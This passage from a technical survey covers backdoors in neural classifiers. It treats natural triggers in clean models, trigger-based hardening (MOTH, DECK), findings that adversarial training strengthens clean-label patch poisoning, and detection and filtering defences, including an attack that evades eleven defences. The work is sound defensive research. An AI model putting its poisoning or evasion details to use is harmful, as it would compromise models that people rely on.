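The 56 models were 20 ImageNet classifiers, 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, 14 language classifiers and two models that analyse computer code. In a VGG16 network (an older image classifier) trained on ImageNet, the search found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture. With the patch added, the network assigned 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. Tao and colleagues compared this patch with an injected one that covered 4.6% of the picture.

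The next table gives success rates averaged over the 20 CIFAR-10 models. A universal trigger must work on images of every class, while a label-specific trigger needs to work only on images of one chosen class. For universal triggers, each model's rate is the highest among the target labels tried.

| Trigger | What it does | Universal | Label-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Covers a small fixed area | 88.31% | 94.52% |
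| Dynamic | Adds a patch whose place and pattern vary by image | 83.58% | 89.22% |
| Input-aware | Changes a few pixels, with a shape that varies by image | 57.73% | 46.99% |
| Composite | Replaces half the image with part of another | 99.95% | 99.96% |
| WaNet | Warps the image | 31.50% | 44.50% |
| Invisible | Adds faint noise that encodes a message | 95.53% | 91.22% |
| Blend | Mixes in a second picture or a pattern | 86.39% | 94.67% |
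| Reflection | Adds an image as if reflected in glass | 79.72% | 83.92% |
| SIG | Adds faint stripes | 68.65% | 73.45% |
| Filter | Applies a photo filter | 67.99% | 68.31% |
| DFST | Gives the image a style, such as sunrise light | 89.78% | 96.64% |

Warping is the clear exception. Tao and colleagues concluded that WaNet has no natural counterpart, because the bent lines it relies on do not occur in ordinary photographs. The near-perfect score for composite triggers is weaker evidence about the models than it seems, because someone who sees half a dog and half an aeroplane might also hesitate over the label. It is therefore doubtful that these triggers meet the condition that a person still recognises the original class.

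The search also found kinds of trigger that no attacker in the survey had used. Tao and colleagues wrote each image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and looked for one fixed change to the waves. The triggers they found in 20 models succeeded 89.40% of the time on average, mostly by altering the images' finest detail.

In language models, a trigger is a word or short phrase inserted into the text. Inserting the word "tomatoes" changed one film-review classifier's answer for 90% of the test reviews. All 14 language classifiers had triggers of at most ten words with success rates above 80%.

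The best of the earlier search tools, which were built to find injected backdoors, found 65 natural backdoors, all patch-type, in the same downloaded models. Any scanner that treats a small, effective trigger as proof of tampering will therefore raise false alarms on clean models.

### Why the dataset is the likely cause

A trigger might exploit quirks of one network's weights or something every network learns from the same images. Tao and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by testing whether triggers transfer between models. Using eight CIFAR-10 networks of different types, they built each trigger on three together, so that it would not fit the quirks of one, and applied it unchanged to the other five. The four triggers were universal and label-specific versions of a patch and a style change. The target class was "cat", and the source class for the label-specific triggers was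 "dog".

Most of these triggers succeeded on more than 70% of images in networks not used in the search. The universal style trigger was weaker on three networks but still changed the prediction for about half the test images, whereas random guessing would put 10% in the target class. The networks had different layers and weights but were all trained on the same images.

Tao and colleagues also tested whether architecture and training settings matter. They built triggers on two networks from one family, such as two ResNets, and tried them on other networks. Most triggers worked better inside the family than outside it, so the architecture has some influence, but the label-specific patch worked almost everywhere. In a second experiment, they retrained a ResNet-18 from scratch, changing one training setting at a time, and reused the triggers from the first transfer test. Changing the number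 of epochs, the learning rate or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) made little difference. Reducing the batch size, the number of images in each training step, from 256 to 128 or 64 lowered the success rates by about 20 percentage points, but they remained around 50% or higher.

Tao and colleagues suspect that the networks all learn the same low-level features, simple patterns of colour and texture that happen to go with a class in the training images. Some triggers fit this explanation well. In an ordinary ImageNet model, a whole-image trigger that made the model classify fish as birds gave the fish images the colour tones of typical bird photographs. But many patch triggers contained nothing a person would connect with the target class.

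The evidence that natural backdoors come from the dataset is indirect. The experiments never changed the training images, and the transfer test used only convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Such networks might share a weakness for the same patterns even if they were trained on different images. The transfer result agrees with the earlier finding that perturbations transfer between networks when they use non-robust features of the data. But a patch can change pixels by any amount, so it can also reverse features that no small perturbation would affect.

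Existing defences perform poorly against natural triggers, which supports the view that these triggers use ordinary features. STRIP, a detector, lays other pictures over an input and flags the input if the model's output hardly changes, since an injected trigger usually dominates whatever is mixed with it. A natural trigger blends into the normal features of the overlaid pictures, and STRIP missed less than 20% of universal patch triggers in only three of 20 ImageNet models. Methods that remove injected backdoors by pruning or retraining on clean data also left most natural ones in place, because the model had learned those features from clean data.

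### Natural backdoors in adversarially trained ImageNet models

If natural triggers rely on fragile low-level features, adversarial training should weaken them. Tao and colleagues tested this on five ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different L2 bounds. They searched each network for a patch trigger and a feature-space trigger. The feature-space trigger changes the style of the whole image, and they measured its size in an encoder's feature maps.

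At small bounds, the search consistently found patch triggers within the size limit that succeeded more than 70% of the time. At ε = 5.0 it found only triggers much larger than the limit, which did not count as natural backdoors. But that model classified only 56.13% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 75.80% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

The large L2 norm of a patch helps explain why small bounds had so little effect. A patch of 22 by 22 pixels covers 1,452 colour values, so changing each by 0.5 gives an L2 norm of about 19, nearly four times the largest bound in the test. Training at ε = 1.0 provides no guarantee against a change of that size. It can only help indirectly, by discouraging the model from using the features that the patch imitates.

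The three-input classifier shows the same partial effect. One step of adversarial training with ε = 0.10 changed its weights to about 2.26, −2.74 and 1.21. An attacker who sets the second input to 1 still usually succeeds, but if all input values are equally likely, the classifier now keeps the answer "class A" in about 10% of cases, up from none before the step.

Results for feature-space triggers were less regular. Their success rate fell to 20.00% at ε = 1.0, where clean accuracy was 70.43%, but at ε = 3.0 the search again found a valid trigger, with a success rate of 60.00%. Models that were harder to fool with adversarial examples were therefore not always harder to attack with a trigger. However, there was only one model for each bound, and a search can miss a trigger that exists, so the rise from 20% to 60% may be partly due to chance.

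One possible reason for the irregular result is that an L2 bound allows very little change per value when the change covers the whole image. An ImageNet picture contains 150,528 values, so even ε = 5.0 allows a change of only about 3.3/255 in each, while a new colour tone changes many values by far more. Adversarial training also pushes a model towards coarse, visible features, and a filter can alter some of these.

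Tao and colleagues concluded that adversarial training helps somewhat against natural backdoors but reduces accuracy considerably. The organisers of TrojAI, a large competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, had already tried it for this purpose. Teams in TrojAI try to tell poisoned models from clean ones, and natural backdoors caused so many false alarms in the second round that NIST, which supplies the models, used adversarial training from the third round on. In the fourth round, the leading team's scanner still labelled 32 clean models as poisoned.

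### Class distance

To compare methods of hardening, researchers need a number for how easily a trigger can move images from one class to another. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Model Orthogonalization*, defined the distance from class a to class b as the size of the smallest trigger T that moves images of a into b:

d(a → b) = min over T of E[ ‖T(x) − x‖ ], with x from class a

To measure the distance from class a to class b, they searched for a trigger patch that sent 90% of 100 class a images to class b. They repeated the search three times and kept the smallest patch, with size defined as the sum of the mask's values. Repeating the measurement with 100 different sets of images for one CIFAR-10 network gave an average distance of 57.48 with a standard deviation of 4.56, so the measurement is fairly stable.

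Class distance can differ by direction, since making a model classify birds as horses may take a larger patch than making it classify horses as birds. Robust accuracy against adversarial examples depends on how far each image is from the boundary between classes, whereas class distance depends on the size of one shared change that moves most of a class across it. A model can therefore have large class distances even when many images are close to the boundary.

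In an ordinary ImageNet model, the distance from turtle to bird was 615, equivalent to a patch of about 14 by 14 pixels, while the distance from dog to cat was 1,058. Turtles were therefore closer to birds than dogs were to cats, which suggests that the model separated some classes by superficial patterns. In an adversarially trained ImageNet model, an attacker needed triggers that looked more like the target class. The distance from dog to cat was 1,598, and the trigger had begun to look like a cat's face. The trigger from turtle to bird included a beak.

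No training method can make a large trigger necessary when a small change really does turn one class into another. For example, two traffic signs in one TrojAI model differed only by an arrow in the centre. Hardening increased the distance between them from 1,842 to 3,964, still smaller than an injected trigger of size 4,215.

### MOTH: training on pairs of patch triggers

Tao and colleagues argued that norm-bounded training protects only partly because it considers small changes around each image separately. A natural trigger is one shared change and may be large at each pixel. Their method, MOTH, therefore trains on the triggers themselves. It starts from a finished model and proceeds in five steps:

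1. For each class, search for a universal trigger that moves all other classes into it, and record which source classes were hardest to move. These pairs probably have the most room to grow.
2. Choose a pair of classes. A scheduler usually picks the pair whose distance is growing fastest, but 30% of the time it picks one at random.
3. Search for two patch triggers together, one from a to b and one from b to a. The search starts from the triggers found the last time this pair came up.
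4. Add each trigger to images of its source class, keep the correct labels, and update the model's weights.
5. Repeat from step 2 until clean accuracy has fallen by a preset amount.

This is still a form of adversarial training, but it searches for the smallest shared trigger instead of the worst small perturbation. The model learns to classify a dog with the "cat" patch on it as a dog, so the patch stops working and the next one has to be larger.

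Tao and colleagues found it important to train on both directions together. When they hardened one direction at a time, the distance from aeroplane to deer shrank while the distance from deer to aeroplane grew, because each step pushed the boundary back towards the other class. On a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, distance increased by an average of 108.62% with paired triggers and 78.90% without them.

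The scheduler saves time because the number of class pairs grows with the square of the number of classes. Ten classes make 45 pairs, and the 43 classes of a German traffic-sign dataset make 903. On the ResNet-20, MOTH took about 30 minutes, while treating every pair equally took about 120 minutes for a similar gain.

MOTH reduced the false alarms from 32 to six on the clean TrojAI models that the leading scanner had labelled as poisoned, and it lowered their accuracy by 0.13 percentage points on average. The six models still flagged had classes that looked very similar, like the two signs that differ by an arrow.

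### DECK: training on whole-image triggers

Patch size is a poor measure of a filter or a style change, because either one alters nearly every pixel. *DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) keeps the general training loop of MOTH but replaces the patch search with a generator of whole-image triggers, which has three main parts.

The encoder is the early part of a network already trained on ImageNet. It stays fixed and converts an image into feature maps. The transformation layer divides each map into regions and applies a different small filter to each, so it can imitate, for example, a photo filter that turns the centre of a picture orange and lightens the edges. The decoder converts the altered maps back into an image. Tao and colleagues trained the decoder once, on ImageNet, to reconstruct ordinary pictures, and then used it for every model they hardened.

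For each pair of classes, the search adjusts the transformation layer and the colour-standardising step before it. The loss is lower when the model assigns the generated image to the target class. Other terms keep the image's structure and encoder features similar to the original's, keep its colours close to those of normal images, and penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The search does not limit how much a pixel's value can change. DECK then adds the generated images to the training data with their correct labels.

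The increase in class distance depended heavily on the decoder. An encoder discards information as it shrinks the feature maps, and a decoder has to fill the gaps. DECK fills them with random values of a realistic size. With this decoder, the class distance of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 rose by 52.66%, compared with 3.52% to 36.30% for three earlier ways of filling the gaps.

To measure the distance between two classes, DECK uses a generator to find a trigger that moves 90% of 100 images from one to the other. The distance is the mean squared difference between the encoder's features for the original and altered images. Training an ordinary ResNet-20 for 250 or 300 epochs raised this distance only from 22.62 to about 24.5, so longer ordinary training does not remove the weakness.

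### Comparing the hardened models with adversarially trained ones

The MOTH and DECK studies used the same five networks, three trained on CIFAR-10 and two on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The adversarially trained versions were trained using PGD with an L∞ bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on SVHN. The table shows averages over the five networks. The two distances have different units, so figures can be compared only within a column.

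| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Patch distance | Whole-image distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.53% | 1.42% | 59.01 | 26.24 |
| Adversarially trained | 81.88% | 47.00% | 153.70 | 38.12 |
| Ordinary, then MOTH | 91.62% | 2.94% | 123.26 | 25.32 |
| Ordinary, then DECK | 91.09% | 1.90% | – | 44.64 |
| Adversarially trained, then MOTH | 81.30% | 47.56% | 229.80 | 35.87 |
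| Adversarially trained, then DECK | 81.57% | 46.64% | – | 49.58 |

DECK gave ordinary models a larger whole-image distance than adversarial training did, and it lowered their clean accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 10.65 for adversarial training. Most of the difference in distance came from a ResNet-32 on SVHN, whose distance rose from 36.40 to 87.20 with DECK but only to 47.54 with adversarial training. Over the other four networks, the distance averaged 35.76 with adversarial training and 34.00 with DECK. DECK roughly matched adversarial training on most of the networks and kept about 11 percentage points more accuracy.

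The measure also favours DECK because it uses the same generator that produced DECK's training images. Tao and colleagues repeated the measurement on two ordinary networks with a different generator, based on photo filters. DECK again gave the largest distances, 58.14 on the ResNet-20 and 41.72 on the ResNet-32, against 39.04 and 23.30 without hardening. This makes it less likely that the gain was specific to one generator. They did not test adversarially trained models this way, so the results do not show whether DECK or adversarial training protects better against filters.

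For patch triggers, adversarial training produced larger distances than MOTH on average, even though MOTH had trained on the kind of patch used to measure distance. On CIFAR-10, distances were about 190 to 210 for the adversarially trained networks and about 93 to 122 for those hardened with MOTH. On SVHN, MOTH did better, with distances of 131 and 161 compared with 90 and 78 for adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of the small CIFAR-10 networks from 88–92% to 74–76%, and that of the SVHN networks by only two to four points.

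Tao and colleagues also measured one network, the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, in both ways:

| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Patch distance | Whole-image distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.52% | 53.49 | 22.62 |
| Adversarially trained | 74.87% | 209.59 | 32.28 |
| MOTH | 90.34% | 109.70 | 25.92 |
| DECK | 90.31% | 64.29 | 34.60 |

MOTH roughly doubled the patch distance and barely affected the filter distance, and DECK did the reverse. Only adversarial training increased both substantially, and it lowered accuracy by almost 17 percentage points. Norm-bounded noise resembles neither a patch nor a filter, so adversarial training probably increases both distances because the model stops using some low-level features. MOTH and DECK remove specific triggers and leave most of the model's other features unchanged, which would also explain why they preserve clean accuracy and add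 almost no resistance to PGD.

A developer can combine adversarial training with backdoor hardening. Hardening the five adversarially trained models with MOTH raised their average patch distance from 153.70 to 229.80, and DECK raised the whole-image distance from 38.12 to 49.58. Neither method lowered clean accuracy or accuracy under PGD by as much as one percentage point, but the models did not regain the accuracy they had lost through adversarial training.

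### Protection limited to the triggers used in training

A larger class distance means an attacker needs a larger trigger of the kind used to measure that distance. To test whether this protection extends to other kinds of trigger, Tao and colleagues put two of their own trigger searches into the MOTH training loop. They hardened one copy of a CIFAR-10 model against patches and another against feature-space style changes. Then they searched both copies for six kinds of natural backdoor.

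| Trigger | Original model | Hardened against patches | Hardened against style changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Dynamic | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Input-aware | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| Composite | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Filter | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0.00% |
| DFST | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |
| *Clean accuracy* | *93.07%* | *91.04%* | *92.02%* |

Training on fixed patches also weakened the dynamic and input-aware triggers, which change a limited number of pixels in other ways. It had much less effect on whole-image triggers. For example, the success rate of DFST fell only from 89.87% to 73.28%. Training on style changes produced the opposite pattern. Composite triggers succeeded every time against both hardened copies. Tao and colleagues explained that hardening removes low-level features, whereas a composite trigger includes half a picture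 of another class and so contains the high-level features that a good classifier should use.

Like norm-bounded training, these methods therefore protect best against changes similar to the ones they trained on. An L^p bound describes those changes by size, while MOTH and DECK describe them by form, as a patch or a style that works on a whole class. The table covers a single model, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models, but the same division appeared in the class distances of the ResNet-20.

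A later attack exploited the assumption that a trigger works on a whole class. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, injected backdoors that respond only when the trigger appears together with a harmless feature found in some images of every class. In their example, the trigger is sunglasses, and a face-recognition system identifies a person wearing them as an administrator only if that person is also smiling. In their tests, the trigger was a plain white square, which many defences easily catch in an ordinary backdoor. None of the eleven defences they tried, including MOTH, proved robust.

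Ma and colleagues attribute this to the defences' reliance on statistics computed over whole classes. That fits MOTH, which searches for a patch that moves most images of a class. A backdoor that responds only to smiling faces would rarely meet that condition. Ma and colleagues' attack tampers with training, so it is not direct evidence about clean models. But class distance would miss some natural backdoors for the same reason, since it requires a trigger to move 90% of the sampled images. A natural trigger that worked on only a third of a class would leave the distance unchanged.

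## Poisoned training data: how adversarial training can strengthen a patch backdoor

Adversarial training on clean data made patch attacks harder. In Tao and colleagues' comparison, it raised the average patch distance from 59 to 154. The effect can reverse when an attacker has already put a patch into the training images. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) compares ordinary and adversarial training of the same networks on the same kind of poisoned data. The patch worked far more often on the adversarially trained networks.

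### One poisoned dataset, two kinds of training

The attack used clean labels. Weng and colleagues placed a small patch in the bottom-right corner of 5% of the training images, all from the target class. The patch measured 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet, where it covers about 0.9% of the picture. On CIFAR-10, 5% of the training set is 2,500 images, or half of the target class. (A single ImageNet class makes up only about 0.1% of that dataset, so the 5% there must refer to something smaller than the full training set.)

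They deliberately chose a weak attack because earlier clean-label attacks used a second network to make the trigger easier to learn, and that step might have interfered with adversarial training. The adversarial training followed Mądry and colleagues, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
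| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

On ImageNet, the attack barely worked after ordinary training but succeeded on about two thirds of images after adversarial training. Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy by 17 percentage points, so a developer who used it to protect against adversarial examples would have ended up with a less accurate model that contained a working backdoor.

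Weng and colleagues then made the attack harder to notice. Each cell in the next table shows the success rate after ordinary training, followed by the rate after adversarial training. The poisoning rate is 5% unless the row gives a different one.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patch | 17.2% → 67.2% | 64.1% → 99.9% | 3.9% → 65.4% |
| Smaller patch (2×2, or 14×14 on ImageNet) | 15.0% → 62.5% | 47.1% → 99.9% | 3.2% → 49.6% |
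| Smallest patch (1×1, or 7×7 on ImageNet) | 12.2% → 57.0% | 31.1% → 69.8% | 3.7% → 18.2% |
| 2.5% of examples poisoned | 11.4% → 58.0% | 30.8% → 95.4% | 1.6% → 46.6% |
| 1% of examples poisoned | 8.4% → 52.6% | 15.2% → 88.9% | 0.6% → 20.8% |
| Patch in a random corner | 4.6% → 59.9% | 31.4% → 95.1% | 3.4% → 63.5% |
| Watermark | 17.7% → 84.9% | 84.2% → 90.9% | 13.4% → 46.8% |
| Blue values set to zero in a small region | – | 33.5% → 72.4% | 1.1% → 16.4% |

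Adversarial training raised the backdoor's success rate in every setting. The largest gaps on CIFAR-10 appear at low poisoning rates. With 1% of the examples poisoned, the model barely learned the patch under ordinary training but learned it almost completely under adversarial training. A single altered pixel was enough for a success rate of 69.8%.

Weng and colleagues also found an increase without PGD when they used interval bound propagation, which passes the whole box of permitted inputs through the network and trains on the worst output that could result. On MNIST, this raised the backdoor's success rate from 36.3% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of the examples poisoned, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 100%, although clean accuracy fell to 50.8%.

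Some of their results fit the trend less well. Denoising layers, which smooth a network's internal feature maps, gave no resistance to PGD on their own, yet they raised the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 64.1% to 99.6%. On MNIST, the success rate was only 20.8% when adversarial training was combined with denoising layers, compared with 67.2% without them. Both robustness to small perturbations and architecture therefore affect how well a network learns a patch.

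### Why the patch gains strength

Weng and colleagues looked at saliency maps, which show how sensitive a network is to each pixel, like the plots of Tsipras and colleagues. On ImageNet pictures, the adversarially trained network again depended more on high-level features that a person would recognise. They concluded that such a network relies on robust features, and that a patch is a robust feature that correlates very strongly with the target label.

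The patch counts as robust because it changes pixel values by much more than the perturbation bound. A white patch over a mid-grey area changes each value by about 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale. PGD with a bound of 8/255 can undo only 0.031 of that change, about 6%, so the patch remains easy for the network to detect at every step of training. The same bound is large enough to reverse many of the faint patterns that an ordinary network would use.

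The Gaussian model shows how this turns into a backdoor. Its strong feature is right for 95% of inputs, and the average of its 10,000 weak features is right for 99.87%. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger, a new feature with the value 1 instead of 0, to half of the inputs in class +1 and leaves the labels correct. An ordinary classifier gets only 0.13% of class +1 wrong, so a rule that assigns every triggered input to class +1 would correct at most 0.07% of the class. An adversarially trained classifier uses only the strong feature and gets 5% of the class wrong, so the same rule would correct 2.5% of the class, nearly 40 times as much. The attack in the inner loop also cannot hide the trigger.

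Correcting those errors also creates the backdoor. The corrected inputs have a strong feature of −1 and carry the trigger, as do most class −1 inputs to which the attacker adds the trigger. An ordinary classifier could still separate the two groups by their weak features. The adversarially trained classifier ignores the weak features, so it must assign both groups to class +1.

The saliency maps are fairly indirect evidence for this explanation, because they show where a network is sensitive, not why it learned the patch. A more direct test would use the robust set, from which Ilyas and colleagues removed most non-robust features. If the explanation is right, adding a patch to those images should produce a stronger backdoor even with ordinary training.

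The blue-channel trigger is a large change in the L∞ norm, although people hardly notice it because human eyes are poor at seeing blue. Setting a pixel's blue value from 128/255 to zero changes it by 16 times the bound, so PGD cannot undo the trigger, just as it cannot undo the white patch. This is consistent with adversarial training more than doubling the trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10, even though Weng and colleagues call it a non-robust, pixel-level feature. The size of the change depends on the picture, since a dark or yellow area has little blue to remove, which may be why the trigger worked less often than the white patch.

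However, a more conspicuous trigger does not always make a better backdoor. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) varied the trigger's strength in the CIFAR-10 images used to train a ResNet-18. As the strength increased, the backdoor's success rate rose to a peak and then declined. One reason is that a very strong trigger makes the poisoned images so easy to classify that they have less influence on what the network learns. The decline is compatible with the findings of Weng and colleagues, who kept the trigger the same and changed the training method.

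### When the bound covers the trigger

If the explanation is right, a trigger small enough for PGD to erase should stop working. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, tested such a trigger on MNIST, a faint "X" in the top-left corner that changed each pixel by at most 0.3, the same bound they used in adversarial training. They used dirty labels and repeated the experiment with each of the ten digits as the target.

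After ordinary training, the "X" trigger succeeded every time once 5% of the data was poisoned. After adversarial training, it succeeded 0–2% of the time with up to 20% of the data poisoned, and 3–6% with 30%. Weng and colleagues used the same bound on the same dataset, but adversarial training made their patch backdoor stronger. The two attacks also differ in their labels, but the opposite results most likely come from the size of each trigger relative to the bound. PGD can remove the "X" from a poisoned image or add it to a clean one, so the mark no longer reliably predicts the label.

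The networks of Manoj and Blum mostly failed to fit the poisoned images. With 5% of the data poisoned, the training error was 7%, compared with 2% on clean data. The training error under attack also rose, from 9% on clean data to 13% with 5% poisoned and about 41% with 30% poisoned. Manoj and Blum proved that this pattern holds more generally if the defender has enough data and can minimise the worst-case error over a set of changes that includes the trigger. Either the error becomes small and the classifier resists the backdoor, or the error stays large and the defender knows to reject the data.

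The theorem does not help against a patch, because a patch falls outside any ordinary perturbation bound. The warning sign of higher training error also disappears. A network that has learned the patch classifies the poisoned images easily even under attack, so they lower the error.

Adversarial training can also fail to remove a backdoor whose trigger fits inside the bound. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a trigger that changes no value by more than 8/255 and imitates the target class's features. Adversarial training reduced its success rate only from 98.0% to 89.7% on a ResNet-18 and from 81.1% to 64.3% on a DenseNet-121. Their attacker controls the training process as well as the data, which makes the attack stronger than poisoning alone.

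### How far later work supports the trade-off

In an independent test reported in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 8/255. Four attacks whose triggers change a limited part of the image still succeeded between 99.8% and 100% of the time. The success rates of three attacks with whole-image triggers fell to between 3% and 8%.

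These results confirm that patches survive adversarial training, but they cannot show that it strengthens them. Most of the attacks used dirty labels and poisoned 10% of the data, and the BadNets patch already succeeded 100% of the time after ordinary training with only 1% poisoned. The increase appears when the attack is weak enough for its success rate to rise, as the clean-label patch was. Gao and colleagues also dispute that the trade-off is general, because the outcome changes with the size and type of the perturbation.

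*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) considers backdoors that a model's owner plants as a watermark, to prove later that a copy is theirs. It proves that every classification task has at least one of three things: such a watermark, a defence against adversarial examples, or a transferable attack, meaning inputs that look ordinary but fool every model trained with comparable resources. A task can have both a watermark and a defence, and the paper constructs a class of simple tasks that do. Its defences are allowed to reject suspicious inputs without classifying them, so we can conclude little from the result about PGD training in particular. But it suggests that the trade-off Weng and colleagues found is a property of certain training methods and triggers, and not a general law.

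### Telling a trigger from a natural feature

Weng and colleagues tried two existing detectors that a defender could use to find and delete images poisoned with their clean-label patch before training. Both did about as well as deleting images from the target class at random. On CIFAR-10 with 5%, 1% and 0.5% of the data poisoned, poisoned images made up 50%, 10% and 5% of the target class. The first detector, spectral signatures, looks for unusual patterns of neuron activity among images of that class. Of the images it removed, 50.1%, 10.6% and 5.2% were poisoned. For the second detector, which divides the activations into two clusters, the shares were 48.2%, 9.6% and 5.0%.

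Both detectors did better against a dirty-label patch in an ordinary network at 5% poisoning, scoring 81.6% and 100%. Both the labels and the training method differ in that comparison, so it does not show how much of the failure comes from adversarial training.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that the difficulty is more basic. Most detectors treat poisoned images as outliers. Statisticians can find outliers reliably when they know what clean data should look like, for example that it follows a normal distribution. Nobody has such a description of photographs, and without one, a trigger looks like any other feature that correlates with a label.

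They give two examples from ImageNet. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and kept the label "cat". Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the network more likely to predict "cat". The labels are correct and cats can wear hats, so a dataset with many such pictures could have arisen without an attacker. In the second, nobody changed the data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", so an attacker can use the ball as a trigger. If the same dataset could come from an attacker or from chance, no method that sees only the data can determine which it was.

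Every defence relies on an assumption about the trigger or the data, and an attacker can try to violate it. Some defences require poisoned images to form a separate group inside the network. Others require the trigger to be small, or poisoned images to reduce accuracy on clean images, which clean-label poisoned images may not do. Adversarial training relies on the trigger being small.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They treat a feature φ as a yes-or-no test on an image, such as "contains a red square". Let g(k) be a model's average output on images with the feature, measured by how clearly it favours their given label, when exactly k other images with the feature were in the training set. The strength of the feature is then

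s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature's strength is the effect of adding one more example that contains it. To estimate this for a simple backdoor, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, changed those images' labels, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their detector flags the images that contain the strongest feature. They argue that if a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defence would have no reason to single out the trigger.

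The strength of a feature depends on the training method because g(k) does. In Weng and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the same patch on 1% of the images succeeded 15.2% of the time with ordinary training and 88.9% with adversarial training. A defender who measured feature strength on ordinary networks could therefore miss a patch that becomes dominant when the final model is trained adversarially.

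### Repair after training

The patch's prominence can also help the defender. Neural Cleanse searches a trained model for a small trigger, then fine-tunes it on images with that trigger so that the model learns to ignore it. Weng and colleagues tested this repair against a complex watermark on CIFAR-10. It reduced the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary network and from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, the success rates after repair were 39.8% and 4.0%, respectively.

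The trigger recovered from the adversarially trained network also looked more like the real one, plausibly because an ordinary network has many weak patterns that could produce the target label, and the search can settle on one of those. Adversarial training leaves fewer of them. But the ordinary networks had learned from dirty-label data and the adversarially trained ones from clean-label data, so some of the difference between 39.3% and 1.2% may come from the type of attack. The repair worked well on simple patches in both cases, leaving at most 2.3%.

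### Filtering out images that resist perturbation

Other researchers changed what happens before or during training. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts adversarial training itself to data poisoning and reports a strong defence against several attacks. Zhao and Wressnegger kept standard adversarial training and removed the images that it handles badly. Their method relies on the fact that a small perturbation easily changes an ordinary network's answer on a clean image but usually fails on an image with a patch the network has learned. It has three stages:

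1. Train an ordinary network on all the data for 20 epochs.
2. Attack every training image with a perturbation of up to 2/255, in five steps. Remove the images on which the network's loss stays low, using a threshold chosen automatically to separate the two groups.
3. Train a new network adversarially on the remaining images, with a bound of 8/255.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. Before filtering, 5% of the images were poisoned in the clean-label attack and 10% in the others.

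| Trigger | Poisoned share after filtering | Success rate, adversarial training alone | Success rate, filtering first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.13% | 100.00% | 1.26% |
| Trojan patch | 0.06% | 100.00% | 1.44% |
| Clean-label patch | 0.00% | 99.97% | 0.59% |
| Input-aware | 0.32% | 99.83% | 6.88% |
| Blend | 10.04% | 3.37% | 2.59% |
| Invisible noise | 10.49% | 7.57% | 4.94% |
| WaNet | 11.52% | 3.61% | 3.31% |

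The filter caught almost none of the whole-image triggers, and the blend attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time after ordinary training on the filtered data. Adversarial training suppressed these triggers. It also suppressed the input-aware trigger, which succeeded 99.93% of the time after ordinary training even though only 0.32% of the remaining images were poisoned. Adversarial training with the filter averaged 82.90% clean accuracy across the seven attacks, about the same as the 83.42% without it. Three of the four rival defences, which are not designed to resist adversarial examples, averaged above 90%.

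The filter depends on the first network having learned the trigger. None of the seven attacks resembles the weak patch of Weng and colleagues, which an ordinary network barely learns at a poisoning rate of 1%. If the first network mostly ignores the patch, the poisoned images would probably be as easy to perturb as clean ones. They could then pass through the filter, and the network trained adversarially in the third stage might learn the patch. The clean-label attack in the table is much easier to detect because it poisons half of the target class and adds perturbations that make the patch easier to learn.

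Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train a Backdoor-Robust Model on a Poisoned Dataset*, use the same resistance but do not train adversarially afterwards. They perturb a random patch of each training image and measure how much the network's output changes. They make the network unlearn the images with the largest changes, which are probably clean, and continue training on the rest. After several rounds the network responds to the trigger but misclassifies clean images, so they treat the images it misclassifies as clean and train a new network on them in the ordinary way. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, the average success rate over five attacks fell from 88.36% to 0.53%, and clean accuracy fell from 87.12% to 85.14%.

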